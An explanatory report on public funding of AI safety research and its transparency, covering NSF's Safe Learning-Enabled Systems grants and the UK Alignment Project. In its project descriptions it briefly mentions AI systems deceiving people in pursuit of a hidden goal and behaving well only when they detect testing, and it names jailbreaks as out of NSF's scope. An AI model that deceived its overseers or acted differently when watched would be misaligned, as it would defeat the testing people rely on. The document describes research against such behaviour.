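# How governments fund AI safety research, and how visible the spending is

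## How governments pay for AI safety research, and what the public can see of it

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (making a system act as its developers and users intend), robustness (keeping it reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile), security, and testing models for dangerous abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do a large share of this research, and universities, non-profit groups and government laboratories do the rest. Governments support it through grants, research contracts, purchases of AI systems, tax relief, prizes and their own testing institutes, and each leaves a different record for legislatures and the public.

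*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. It calls for more public and private investment in all four, because investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace work on safety. Public spending on AI research of any kind is modest. The Washington think tank CSIS, in its *Innovation Lightbulb*, put US federal spending on non-defence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. The private figure covers far more than research, and neither figure shows how much goes to safety.

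### What companies fund by themselves

Companies have a commercial reason to fund much of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer, began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assesses whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. Work on human feedback made up 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal numbers, made up 24%. Three kinds of research had few or no papers and little prospect of a stronger commercial motive later: building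 models that misbehave on purpose to test safety methods on (one paper), the safety of many AI systems interacting (none), and systems that are safe by design, for instance with a formal proof of how they will behave (two).

The counts are more than two years old and leave out any work the companies didn't publish. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness research in particular is undercounted, since publishing a defence can help an attacker. Their percentages are probably more out of date than their account of the incentives.

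Safety research pays less attention to products already on the market than to models in the laboratory. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Since the university share was also low, profit cannot fully explain this neglect. Researchers outside the companies have little access to records of how people use the products and what goes wrong.

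Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies have less commercial reason to prevent rare catastrophes than to fix hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Customers notice hallucinations, so a firm that eliminated them would take business from its rivals. A firm that halves a small chance of disaster has nothing to show customers, and it has spent money that its rivals put into their next model. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, offers evidence that suggests neglect but doesn't measure what companies spend on safety: press reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

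### Who should pay

Economists have a standard argument for funding such work through taxes. When one laboratory pays for a discovery, its competitors read the paper or hire the staff, so the laboratory collects only part of the benefit. A company seeking its own profit will therefore do less of the research than is worthwhile for society as a whole. Tests of AI models are a clear example. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, one group's use of a good public test takes nothing away from another's, and regulators, customers and other researchers all gain from a test that a single organisation paid to build.

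Something similar can happen between a developer and its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety and only then bargains with each firm over the fee. Suppose that $1 million of safety training would raise the firms' profits by $1.5 million, and that the supplier could capture half of that gain through bargaining. The supplier would recover only $750,000, so it would not do the training, even though the industry as a whole would gain $500,000. Competition generally pushes the firms that use the model, by contrast, to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, so it applies to everyday failures such as bad advice from a chatbot.

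Research groups also have to pay for staff and computing time before they know whether an idea works. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts which of 105 research areas an extra $10 million over two years could move forward. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but beyond the reach of that sum, including the security of AI supply chains and methods for extracting information that a model contains but does not output. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes over several years. Many areas had ratings from only three or four people, so the list is a rough guide.

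AI can also harm people who are neither its developer nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fabricated intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not have to account for.

AI developers, rather than taxpayers, should arguably pay for safety research. A developer chooses to build the product, earns the revenue and creates the risk. Drug companies, similarly, pay for the clinical trials of their own medicines. Several proposals would shift the cost to developers. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends transparency rules, clearer liability, insurance and government purchasing policies that would make safety commercially worthwhile. Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a jointly owned mutual insurer, which would have its own reasons to fund shared safety research.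 Developers might not resist an obligation that applied to all of them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago, who has modelled competition between AI firms with two co-authors, told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that shared constraints can relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines whether a lab should take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Gan's model does not include public funding. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety work, most heavily at the start, lowers the chance to 51%. Gan assumed the risks rather than estimating them, but if anything like this is right, much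 of the remedy depends on how companies spend their own budgets.

Developers cannot be made to fund all safety work well. Liability works poorly when nobody can trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this difficulty for AI. Trout concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative methods with no bearing on their policyholders' existing products, and he regards public grants as essential for exploratory research. A company that designs its own safety tests, or hires the people who do, has a reason to prefer easy ones, so Delaney and colleagues favour outside money for testing however much the companies spend. OpenAI has also argued for independent work on ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", as Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

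So the objection is convincing for work that improves a product, but much less so for speculative research and independent testing. Even there, the industry could pay. Gan notes that another economist, Charles Jones, has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, should finance safety research. Developers would then pay for the work, and a public body could still choose it.

### Seven channels

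A government can announce several kinds of funding at once. In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million of AI measures, not all of them for safety. *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, from UA.News, lists £120 million for a testing institute, £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, £60 million for research and procurement contracts, and £15 million for a prize among the measures. These kinds of funding differ in who chooses the work, who bears the loss if it fails, and when the money arrives.

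With a grant, the government funds research but does not buy the results. Researchers propose the work, usually in answer to a call that sets the themes, and reviewers choose among the proposals. The government pays in advance or in instalments as costs arise. If the idea fails, the public loses its money and the researchers owe little more than an account of what they did. Universities are the usual recipients, but *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) found that companies received 23% of the 19,459 federal AI grants in the US between 2017 and May 2023, against 6% in other fields. People from industry can also help judge proposals. *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* (Computer Weekly) reported that a vice-president of Google DeepMind would chair the panel for a British award of up to £40 million over six years.

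Under a procurement contract, a government buys a specified product or service. The U.S. Code, in *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements*, reserves this form mainly for purchases "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". The agency writes the specification and so chooses the work. If the price is fixed, the supplier is paid on delivery or at agreed stages and bears the risk of failure, but the public bears most of that risk if the agency has agreed to reimburse costs. The Code's stated purposes in this area include maximising competition for contracts but only encouraging it for grants.

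An other transaction agreement lets a US federal agency fund research or prototypes outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. Only agencies authorized by Congress can sign one, and the Department of Defense uses them most. Typically the agency describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the two sides negotiate nearly everything else, including rights to data and inventions. They may share the costs and risk, and the agency usually pays as the company reaches milestones.

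With a tax credit, the company chooses its own research and subtracts part of the spending from its tax bill. No official has to approve the idea beforehand, and a failed project can qualify as readily as a successful one. If a project fails, a company with a 20% credit still loses 80% of what it spent. The company receives the credit only after it has spent its own money and filed a return. A young firm without profits may wait years for it, unless the credit is refundable, meaning that the tax authority pays cash to firms that owe no tax.

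Prizes shift more of the risk to researchers. The sponsor sets a goal, competitors decide how to reach it, and the sponsor pays only the winners, at the end. Prizes suit goals that judges can check and groups that can cover their own costs if they lose.

Governments can also support researchers by giving them free time on large computers that the government owns or rents. The British award for basic AI research came with computing time worth tens of millions of pounds on top of the £40 million. Researchers propose projects, the operator of the computers allocates the hours, and each project receives the support as it uses them. The public bears the cost even if an experiment produces nothing useful. Companies also give support in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, twice the public money for the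 laboratory, though the value of the credits depends on the prices the companies set.

Finally, a government can employ the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a Straits Times report on the extra £120 million. Ministers and managers choose the work, and the state bears all the risk and spends steadily on salaries and running costs. IFP, a US think tank, argues that policymakers need their own team of this kind to judge, for example, when a freely downloadable model poses an unacceptable biological risk.

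### Votes, tax relief and additional research

Governments normally fund grants, contracts, prizes and institutes from an appropriation, which is money that a legislature votes for a stated purpose, usually each year. If Congress votes $50 million for a programme, the agency cannot spend $60 million on it without further authority, and the programme needs a new vote the following year. The stated purpose can be broad, however, so a small safety programme may not be visible within a department's total.

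A tax credit is a type of tax expenditure, which is revenue that a government gives up through a credit, deduction or exemption. Legislatures usually don't vote on the total amount. A 20% credit costs $20 million if companies claim for $100 million of research and $200 million if they claim for $1 billion. The treasury can only estimate the cost until companies file their returns. The credit continues until it expires or the legislature changes the law.

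The amount a government spends is a poor guide to how much research it gains. Additionality is the research that would not have happened without public support. Suppose a company would spend £10 million on safety research anyway, and a 20% credit persuades it to spend £11 million. The company claims 20% of the full £11 million, so the public pays £2.2 million for £1 million of additional research, or about 45p of additional research for every pound. Now suppose a funder gives the same £2.2 million to a university group that would otherwise have found £700,000 elsewhere for the project. The additional research comes to £1.5 million, or about 68p for every pound.

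The order would reverse if the credit prompted far more spending, or if the university had another funder ready to pay for everything. A company might also relabel existing work as safety research and claim the credit for it, which would raise the government's costs without adding any research. Economists can't observe what would have happened without the money, so they estimate it, usually by comparing supported researchers or firms with similar ones that received no support.

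### Five questions about visibility

Because the channels work so differently, a fair comparison of their openness needs the same questions for each programme:

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? A yearly vote gives members an occasion to ask what the money did. Standing tax relief may go for years without one.
2. Does the funder name the recipients? A total without names leaves outsiders unable to look for favouritism or conflicts of interest.
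3. Does it publish the terms? For a grant these may be routine. For the purchase of an AI system they can settle what the government may do with it.
4. Does anyone publish the results, including the disappointing ones?
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? Funders like to announce awards. They have less reason to announce that they ended a project early or that a company turned down their conditions.

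The legislature and the public may see different information. A committee can hold closed briefings, demand documents and, in defence matters, read classified budget papers. Everyone else relies on award notices (the published records of who won a contract and usually for how much), audit reports and freedom of information requests. In an early American dispute, in late 2023, the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about research grants that the agency planned to make through its new AI Safety Institute. Neither the agency's public statements nor the committee's letter named the intended recipients. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report, identified one as the think tank RAND, citing unnamed sources. The difference can also run the other way, when an institute publishes its test results but its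 budget is part of a departmental total, so legislators never vote on it separately.

Officials and companies give three main reasons for secrecy. The most obvious is security, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of how testers got past its safeguards, could serve as instructions. That is a reason to withhold some results, but only occasionally a reason to hide the size of an award or the name of the recipient.

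Testers and researchers may need access to unreleased models or to a developer's internal records, which may contain trade secrets. Companies attach conditions to such access, and Strauss and colleagues observe that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require corporate approval before publication. Concern about trade secrets also keeps prices and contract terms out of public view, sometimes with good reason, since a rival could use them in the next round of bidding.

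The third reason is speed. The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, and an open call with outside review can take most of a year, by which time the model to be studied may be obsolete. Negotiated agreements and funders with lighter procedures are appealing because they are faster. But an agency that has to make an award quickly can still publish the details afterwards.

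## Grants from the US National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, funds much of the basic research in American universities. It receives roughly 55,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000 of them. In February 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme for AI safety. A learning-enabled system has a component that learned its behaviour from data, so the term covers self-driving cars as well as chatbots.

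NSF planned to award $20 million in grants over two rounds through its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Each round could fund up to five smaller projects, of at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four larger ones, of at most $1.5 million over four years. Only American universities and non-profit organisations could apply.

### What applicants had to show

NSF wanted evidence about the safety of a whole system, either a mathematical proof or careful measurement. For a delivery robot that recognises pedestrians with a camera, a high score on a fixed set of test photographs would not have been enough. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, for instance that the robot never hits anyone, and list the conditions under which the claim would hold, such as a dry pavement and a top speed. They also had to propose a method for checking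 how far the system met the claim and a plan for testing that method in simulations and prototypes. Teams asking for more than $800,000 had to experiment on an actual system. NSF's rule was to return without review any proposal that left out a required part.

The programme covered much of what people now call AI safety. NSF's list of unwanted behaviour included misplaced confidence in unfamiliar situations and "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the alignment problem fairly well. The programme also invited work on reading the internal logic of trained models. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded defences against deliberate attackers, so research on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards, was out of scope.

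### The private partners

Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. That would be a quarter of the planned $20 million if NSF counted the grant towards that total. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, was also a partner, and neither organisation is an AI company.

NSF kept control of funding decisions. Three to ten outside experts usually review a proposal, an NSF programme officer makes a recommendation, and a division director acts on it. Staff of the two philanthropies could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, but they could observe the reviews and read the proposals, panel summaries, and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. NSF also agreed to send them each project's annual and final reports.

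These rules deal with the most obvious conflict of interest. They also let private donors see much more of the programme than taxpayers could, though taxpayers probably paid for most of it.

### What the money paid for

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or almost $1 million each on average. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems and other machines that act in the physical world. For instance, a University of Virginia team set out to stress-test self-driving car software with rare but realistic scenarios and correct the faults it found. A Harvard project on generative AI was one of the exceptions.

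One project in the more typical group is "Guaranteed Tubes", which Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois leads with colleagues there and at the University of South Carolina. In control theory, a tube is the region around a planned path that a vehicle will provably stay inside. Engineers can calculate a tube for a conventional aircraft or car, but doing so is much harder when the vehicle keeps learning as it travels and meets obstacles its designers did not foresee. Tucker, writing for the university, mentions transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure as possible uses.

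The University of Wisconsin–Madison won a grant for algorithms that detect when data differ from what a system was trained on. One probable product is *HaloScope* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting hallucinations. Training a hallucination detector ordinarily requires people to label many answers as true or false, but HaloScope uses unlabelled answers. It estimates which answers are false from patterns in the model's internal representations of them, then trains a classifier on those estimates. The method outperformed its competitors on a range of question-answering datasets and with several families of language models. Du, Li and colleagues leave for later work the case in which new questions differ from the data used to build the detector, which is close to the problem the grant was meant to address.

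Proposals for the second round were due in January 2024. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois were among the winners and received $800,000, the maximum for a smaller project. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes their plan to replace some human labelling with measures computed from a language model's output. These would test whether the model recognises unfamiliar situations, answers similar questions consistently, and serves the user's objectives without misleading them. If a model's weights are public, Zhao and Zhang would retrain it to behave better. With closed models they can only adjust the prompts, so the method may be weaker for the products that most people use.

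### One award in the public record

Finding out what became of this money requires combining several sources. A second-round award to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, an engineer at Georgia Tech, shows how much a reader can learn from them.

The most informative document is the call for proposals, which made the criteria, size limits and reporting requirements public before anyone applied. It also told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", so a search for those letters in NSF's award database should bring up grants from both rounds. The public can't see which proposals were rejected. NSF's announcement of the first round did not include the number of applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether the money ran out before all the good proposals were funded. Knowing that would help anyone deciding how much to spend on the field.

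NSF's award record for *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* gives an award number (2415479), a period from October 2024 to September 2027, and an abstract. The project will combine controllers that rely on a model of how a machine behaves with controllers that learn by trial and error. A copy of the record on a website for researchers in the field omits the amount, which NSF's own award search normally includes. The full title begins with "Collaborative Research", a label for projects that several institutions share. Each partner can hold a separate linked award, so a single record may show only part of the project's cost.

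The abstract gives little idea of why this proposal won. Several of its sentences repeat the call for proposals almost word for word, and it ends with a standard statement that the project met NSF's two general criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. The reviewers' opinions are confidential. Outside the review, NSF sends them only to the applicant, without the reviewers' names, and, in this programme, to the two philanthropies.

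Federal law also requires a single searchable website of government spending, USAspending.gov, but it is a poor tool for finding safety research. Each grant carries a catalogue number, and this programme's number, 47.070, covers all of NSF's computing directorate. Grant descriptions are often short or vague. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) took 55 catalogue numbers from federal grant programmes whose calls mentioned AI, searched the 2024 spending records for AI terms, and found them under only 36 of the numbers. They point out that some of the other grants may have involved no AI, but they also found clerical errors that attach a programme to the wrong number or to several at once.

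The final way to trace the grants is through published papers. NSF requires researchers to acknowledge its support and that of the two philanthropies, and it runs a public repository that links papers to award numbers. The text of a paper may appear later. For example, the repository withheld *The Value of Out-of-distribution Data*, a paper from an unrelated NSF award, until 1 December 2026. Acknowledgements can also be hard to interpret. *HaloScope* credits two NSF awards by number, without naming the programme behind either, and does not mention Open Philanthropy. It also credits the Air Force, the Navy, a fellowship from a trading firm, another philanthropic fund, and gifts from Google and Meta. With so many funders, it is impossible to tell from the record what the NSF funding added.

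Vamvoudakis must submit a short report for the general public on the outcomes of the Georgia Tech award within 120 days of the grant's end, by late January 2028. This will be the main public account of the results, and NSF will post it exactly as he writes it. NSF said it would count the programme a success if developers of future systems could explain why their products were safe to deploy and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Developers can take years to adopt research in this way, and grant reporting ends soon after the funding, so the report may come too early to show whether the research was useful.

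### Conditions on AI grants in general

A call for proposals also determines what recipients may do with the money, since agencies can rarely add rules once a grant has begun. Bateyko and Levy examined how agencies use this power in AI grants generally, not in safety research specifically. Their study includes no NSF grants because NSF publishes its calls on its own site.

Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 federal calls for funding applications, known as notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), from Grants.gov. The collection covers 2009 to 2024 and does not include the defence and intelligence agencies. They searched it for terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 matches, and kept the 407 in which AI was a real part of the programme. In 109 of these, the agency only suggested AI as a tool, for example to predict which tenants were at risk of eviction. The rest funded AI directly, mostly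 through research or training.

Only nine of the 407 calls, about 2%, included criteria or restrictions specific to AI. The Department of Energy asked applicants in one programme to describe their AI methods and name the staff responsible. The National Institute of Justice, in a 2018 programme against human trafficking, required researchers to hand over prototypes for outside auditing. Other agencies discouraged or banned AI. The count is incomplete because agencies don't have to upload the full text of a call to Grants.gov, but the missing calls would have to be very different from the others to change the result much.

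The rules are stricter when an agency buys AI than when it awards a grant. Under the White House's 2025 policy, an agency that buys AI for a high-impact use, such as some decisions in policing or medicine, must assess its effects on civil rights, test it before use, monitor it afterwards and consult the people affected. The policy does not apply to grants, and neither did its predecessor under President Biden. Bateyko and Levy found 25 calls for grant proposals in areas where a purchase might have required these checks. One invited projects that would predict which people on probation or parole were likely to reoffend.

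The Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing, but some local officials used them with facial recognition to watch tenants and justify evictions. This broke no condition of the grant. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants, but cameras never appeared in its spending records for the programme.

Bateyko and Levy's findings prompted proposals for reform. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* recommends that applicants disclose their plans to use AI, that technical experts sit on review panels, and that agencies check on risky uses after the award. It acknowledges that heavy requirements could drive away good applicants. The case for such rules is weaker for safety research than for policing or housing, because a university that tests a hallucination detector on a public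 model is not making decisions about anyone's home or liberty, and NSF's call already required each team to explain in detail how it would test its claims. Still, disclosure would add little work for such projects and would make the spending easier to find.

### After the second round

In February 2025 the programme's researchers met other AI safety researchers at a workshop in Philadelphia organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), sets out a broader agenda than the 2023 call. Most of the funded researchers came from control theory, formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software) or work on computer-controlled machines, so specialists in language models and learning theory also took part. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, the topic that NSF had excluded, and called for more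 research on corrupted training data in robots and in AI agents that use other software.

The report also makes the familiar argument that safety research needs public money because companies find it hard to turn safety into revenue. Many of the participants held NSF grants or might seek them, so they stood to benefit from that conclusion. The report is a plan for future work and does not assess what the first two rounds achieved.

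NSF's page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* is now marked "Archived", with no date, reason or successor listed. NSF had planned only two rounds, so the programme may have ended as planned. Either way, researchers now have to look for funding outside the programme. Zhao and Zhang had told Adams that they planned to ask NSF for more support when their first grant ended, because they saw language model safety as a long-term subject.

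In July 2025, the White House called for funding for research on alignment and related problems, a week before Britain announced its own £15 million programme, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The call did not itself appropriate money or reopen NSF's archived programme. Relatively small sums can matter in this field. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. NSF's first round was nearly as large, although its 11 grants were only about a thousandth of the number NSF awards in a year.

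NSF has also funded AI safety research outside the programme. It gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform on which academics can examine the internal computations of large language models. That grant was equal to more than four-fifths of the programme's first round, but a search for "SLES" would miss it. Any estimate of what NSF spends on AI safety therefore depends on reading individual awards and judging which ones count.

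### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? Only as part of a larger total. Congress votes NSF's budget every year, and NSF decided how much of it to offer for this programme.
2. Does the funder name the recipients? Yes. NSF publishes the institution, the lead researcher and an award number.
3. Does it publish the terms? Mostly. The call and the standard grant conditions are public, as are the philanthropies' rights to information. The public gets an abstract in place of the full proposal, which forms part of the award.
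4. Does anyone publish the results? In part. Papers and outcomes reports are public, but the researchers write both, and a disappointing project may leave little more than a brief summary. NSF can use the fuller project reports when it reports to Congress.
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? A refusal does not: NSF informs the applicant privately. The end of the programme left a one-word status on a web page.

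## The UK Alignment Project: grants from public and private money

The Alignment Project is a British fund for research on alignment and on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing institute, launched it on 30 July 2025. Its 15 backers besides AISI include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), along with philanthropic funds, investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. NSF's programme, by comparison, had two philanthropic partners and no AI companies.

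The government announced more than £15 million for the fund at its launch (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*), and the total reached £27 million in February 2026. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the backers may consider larger ones. Researchers in any country could apply to the first round. Companies could also apply, whereas NSF's programme excluded them.

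### Two stages and a research sponsor

Applicants started with an expression of interest. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI allowed 500 words for the problem and a possible solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Researchers had six weeks to apply, and AISI planned to tell them a week after the deadline whether they had made the shortlist. AISI judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five.

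AISI then assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor from its own staff. For three or four weeks the sponsor advised on methods, risks and costs, and read the full application before the team submitted it. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept sponsors off the panel because they would naturally want the proposals they had helped improve to win, a risk it called "advocacy bias" in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

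Sponsors probably help newcomers most. An economist or physicist may have a promising method but little idea which alignment problem it suits, and a specialist can help with that. But the sponsors also screened the expressions of interest, so AISI's researchers had a lot of influence over which ideas reached the panel and in what form.

The fund covers all eligible costs but pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. A team with £450,000 for 18 months would spend about £25,000 a month before being reimbursed. A university can manage that more easily than a small non-profit. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one payment in advance.

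Recipients can also ask for computing time. AWS offered up to £5 million in credits for its cloud computers, so that academics could run larger experiments than their universities can usually afford. For-profit companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, with a private investor taking a share of the business. Researchers keep the intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the project can pass on to others. The clarification document doesn't name these others, who could presumably include the AI companies that back the fund.

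### The first 60 projects

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with about one in five across all of NSF's programmes. The British figure overstates the competition, because an expression of interest takes much less work than a full NSF proposal. Nearly 60% of the shortlisted teams won funding. If the 60 winners shared the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000.

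One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. Language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions, errors and attempts at manipulation. LawZero wants its system to track where a piece of text came from and how far to trust it. One component would propose hypotheses and another would check them, and the two would communicate in ordinary language so that people could follow the reasoning. These messages help only if they reflect what the components are computing, which is hard to verify. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people in pursuit of a hidden goal.

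Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. With colleagues, they are applying the same mathematics to AI systems. Part of the project concerns memory, which a developer can control in an AI system but an employer can't control in an employee. For instance, a system with no record of earlier safety tests might have less evidence for telling a test from real use, and so less opportunity to behave well only when someone is checking.

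Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the training process. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce its errors. Many different settings of these numbers give similarly low errors, and developers can't easily predict which one a training run will reach. This is a safety problem if only some of those settings produce a well-behaved model. Silverstein helped develop an alternative method called Energy Conserving Descent, which uses ideas from the physics of a moving body whose total energy stays constant. Its outcomes follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could in principle calculate how likely each kind of solution is and adjust the training to favour the safer ones. The Stanford team will test whether this works on models of a meaningful size.

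Some of this work is in areas that Delaney and colleagues found companies neglecting. Scientist AI is meant to be safe by design. A Canadian project led by Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto studies interactions among many AI systems, using game theory to look for guarantees about agents that work together.

### Where the £27 million came from

UK AISI describes the total as the original £15 million plus £12 million that arrived by February 2026. The announcements give amounts for only a few of the contributions.

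| Backer | Published contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | Up to C$1 million, for Canadian research only |
| AWS | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and ARIA | No separate figures |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | No figure |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | No figures |
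| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | No figures |

OpenAI gave $7.5 million, announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant, which is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. Canada's share is worth a little over £500,000. The government's statements don't make clear whether the AWS credits count towards the total. If the credits don't count, about £21 million has no named source in the published figures.

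The Canadian money is the easiest to trace. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reported that CIFAR would reserve it for research in Canada. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that it went to four projects, each receiving C$165,000 for one year with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, which leaves C$340,000 of CIFAR's C$1 million, enough to extend only two of the four projects at the same rate.

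One of the four, led by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, concerns failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail in 30,000 of them. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use to estimate such small risks.

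The Canadian arrangement also suggests that the Alignment Project's £27 million is not fully pooled. Some backers accept applications from companies and others don't. AISI recommended that the projects it funds directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. Each funding agreement is between the recipient's institution and the particular funder or funders. The backers share an application process and a review, but at least some keep control of their own money.

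Parliament approved only the British public money in the fund. AISI, UKRI and ARIA received their money through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose spending Parliament approves every year. The fund was a tiny part of DSIT's budget, so Parliament did not vote separately on the Alignment Project. The Canadian and Australian contributions came from public bodies that answer to their own legislatures. No legislature approved the money from companies, philanthropies and investors. Because no split has been published, outsiders cannot calculate how much of the £27 million came from British taxpayers.

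In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the project to Parliament as a consortium distributing "up to £27m". His written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, does not show how much each contributor gave, but he had been asked about preparing for a loss of control over AI, not for a breakdown of the funding. The total varies between sources. The February press release described £27 million as available, the fund's website later listed more than £27 million as awarded, and former AISI staff have called it a £30 million project.

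The British government discloses the fund's rules better than its spending. It published the fund's aims, eligibility rules and timetable in *The Alignment Project*, a listing on its grant-finding website. AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request the missing figures under freedom of information law, although officials may refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality. ARIA is exempt from that law. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move AISI to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). Following AISI's spending from year to year will now require the accounts of two departments.

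### Company money and the choice of projects

OpenAI sells some of the systems that this research is about. If a researcher showed convincingly that OpenAI's methods for controlling those systems will fail, the finding would help the public but embarrass the company. If companies can steer the fund, they might favour research that improves their products over research that shows those products are unsafe.

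OpenAI states that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. This is credible because full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI expected to decide by mid-November, before OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026. At the average award, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, so the field would have lost research if AISI had turned the money down.

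The fund's overall rules are looser than OpenAI's description of its own role. Under UK AISI's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", but the guidance doesn't specify those criteria. Anthropic and AWS backed the fund from the start, so the rule covered them before anyone had applied. Nothing in the public documents shows that either company used the rule to favour or block a project.

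Company funders could also affect what researchers publish after selection. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. Ordinary grants would generally follow standard reporting rules, but investors might have concerns about commercially sensitive information. AISI advised researchers to clarify this with their funder before releasing results, though a university team would want the answer in writing before it signed.

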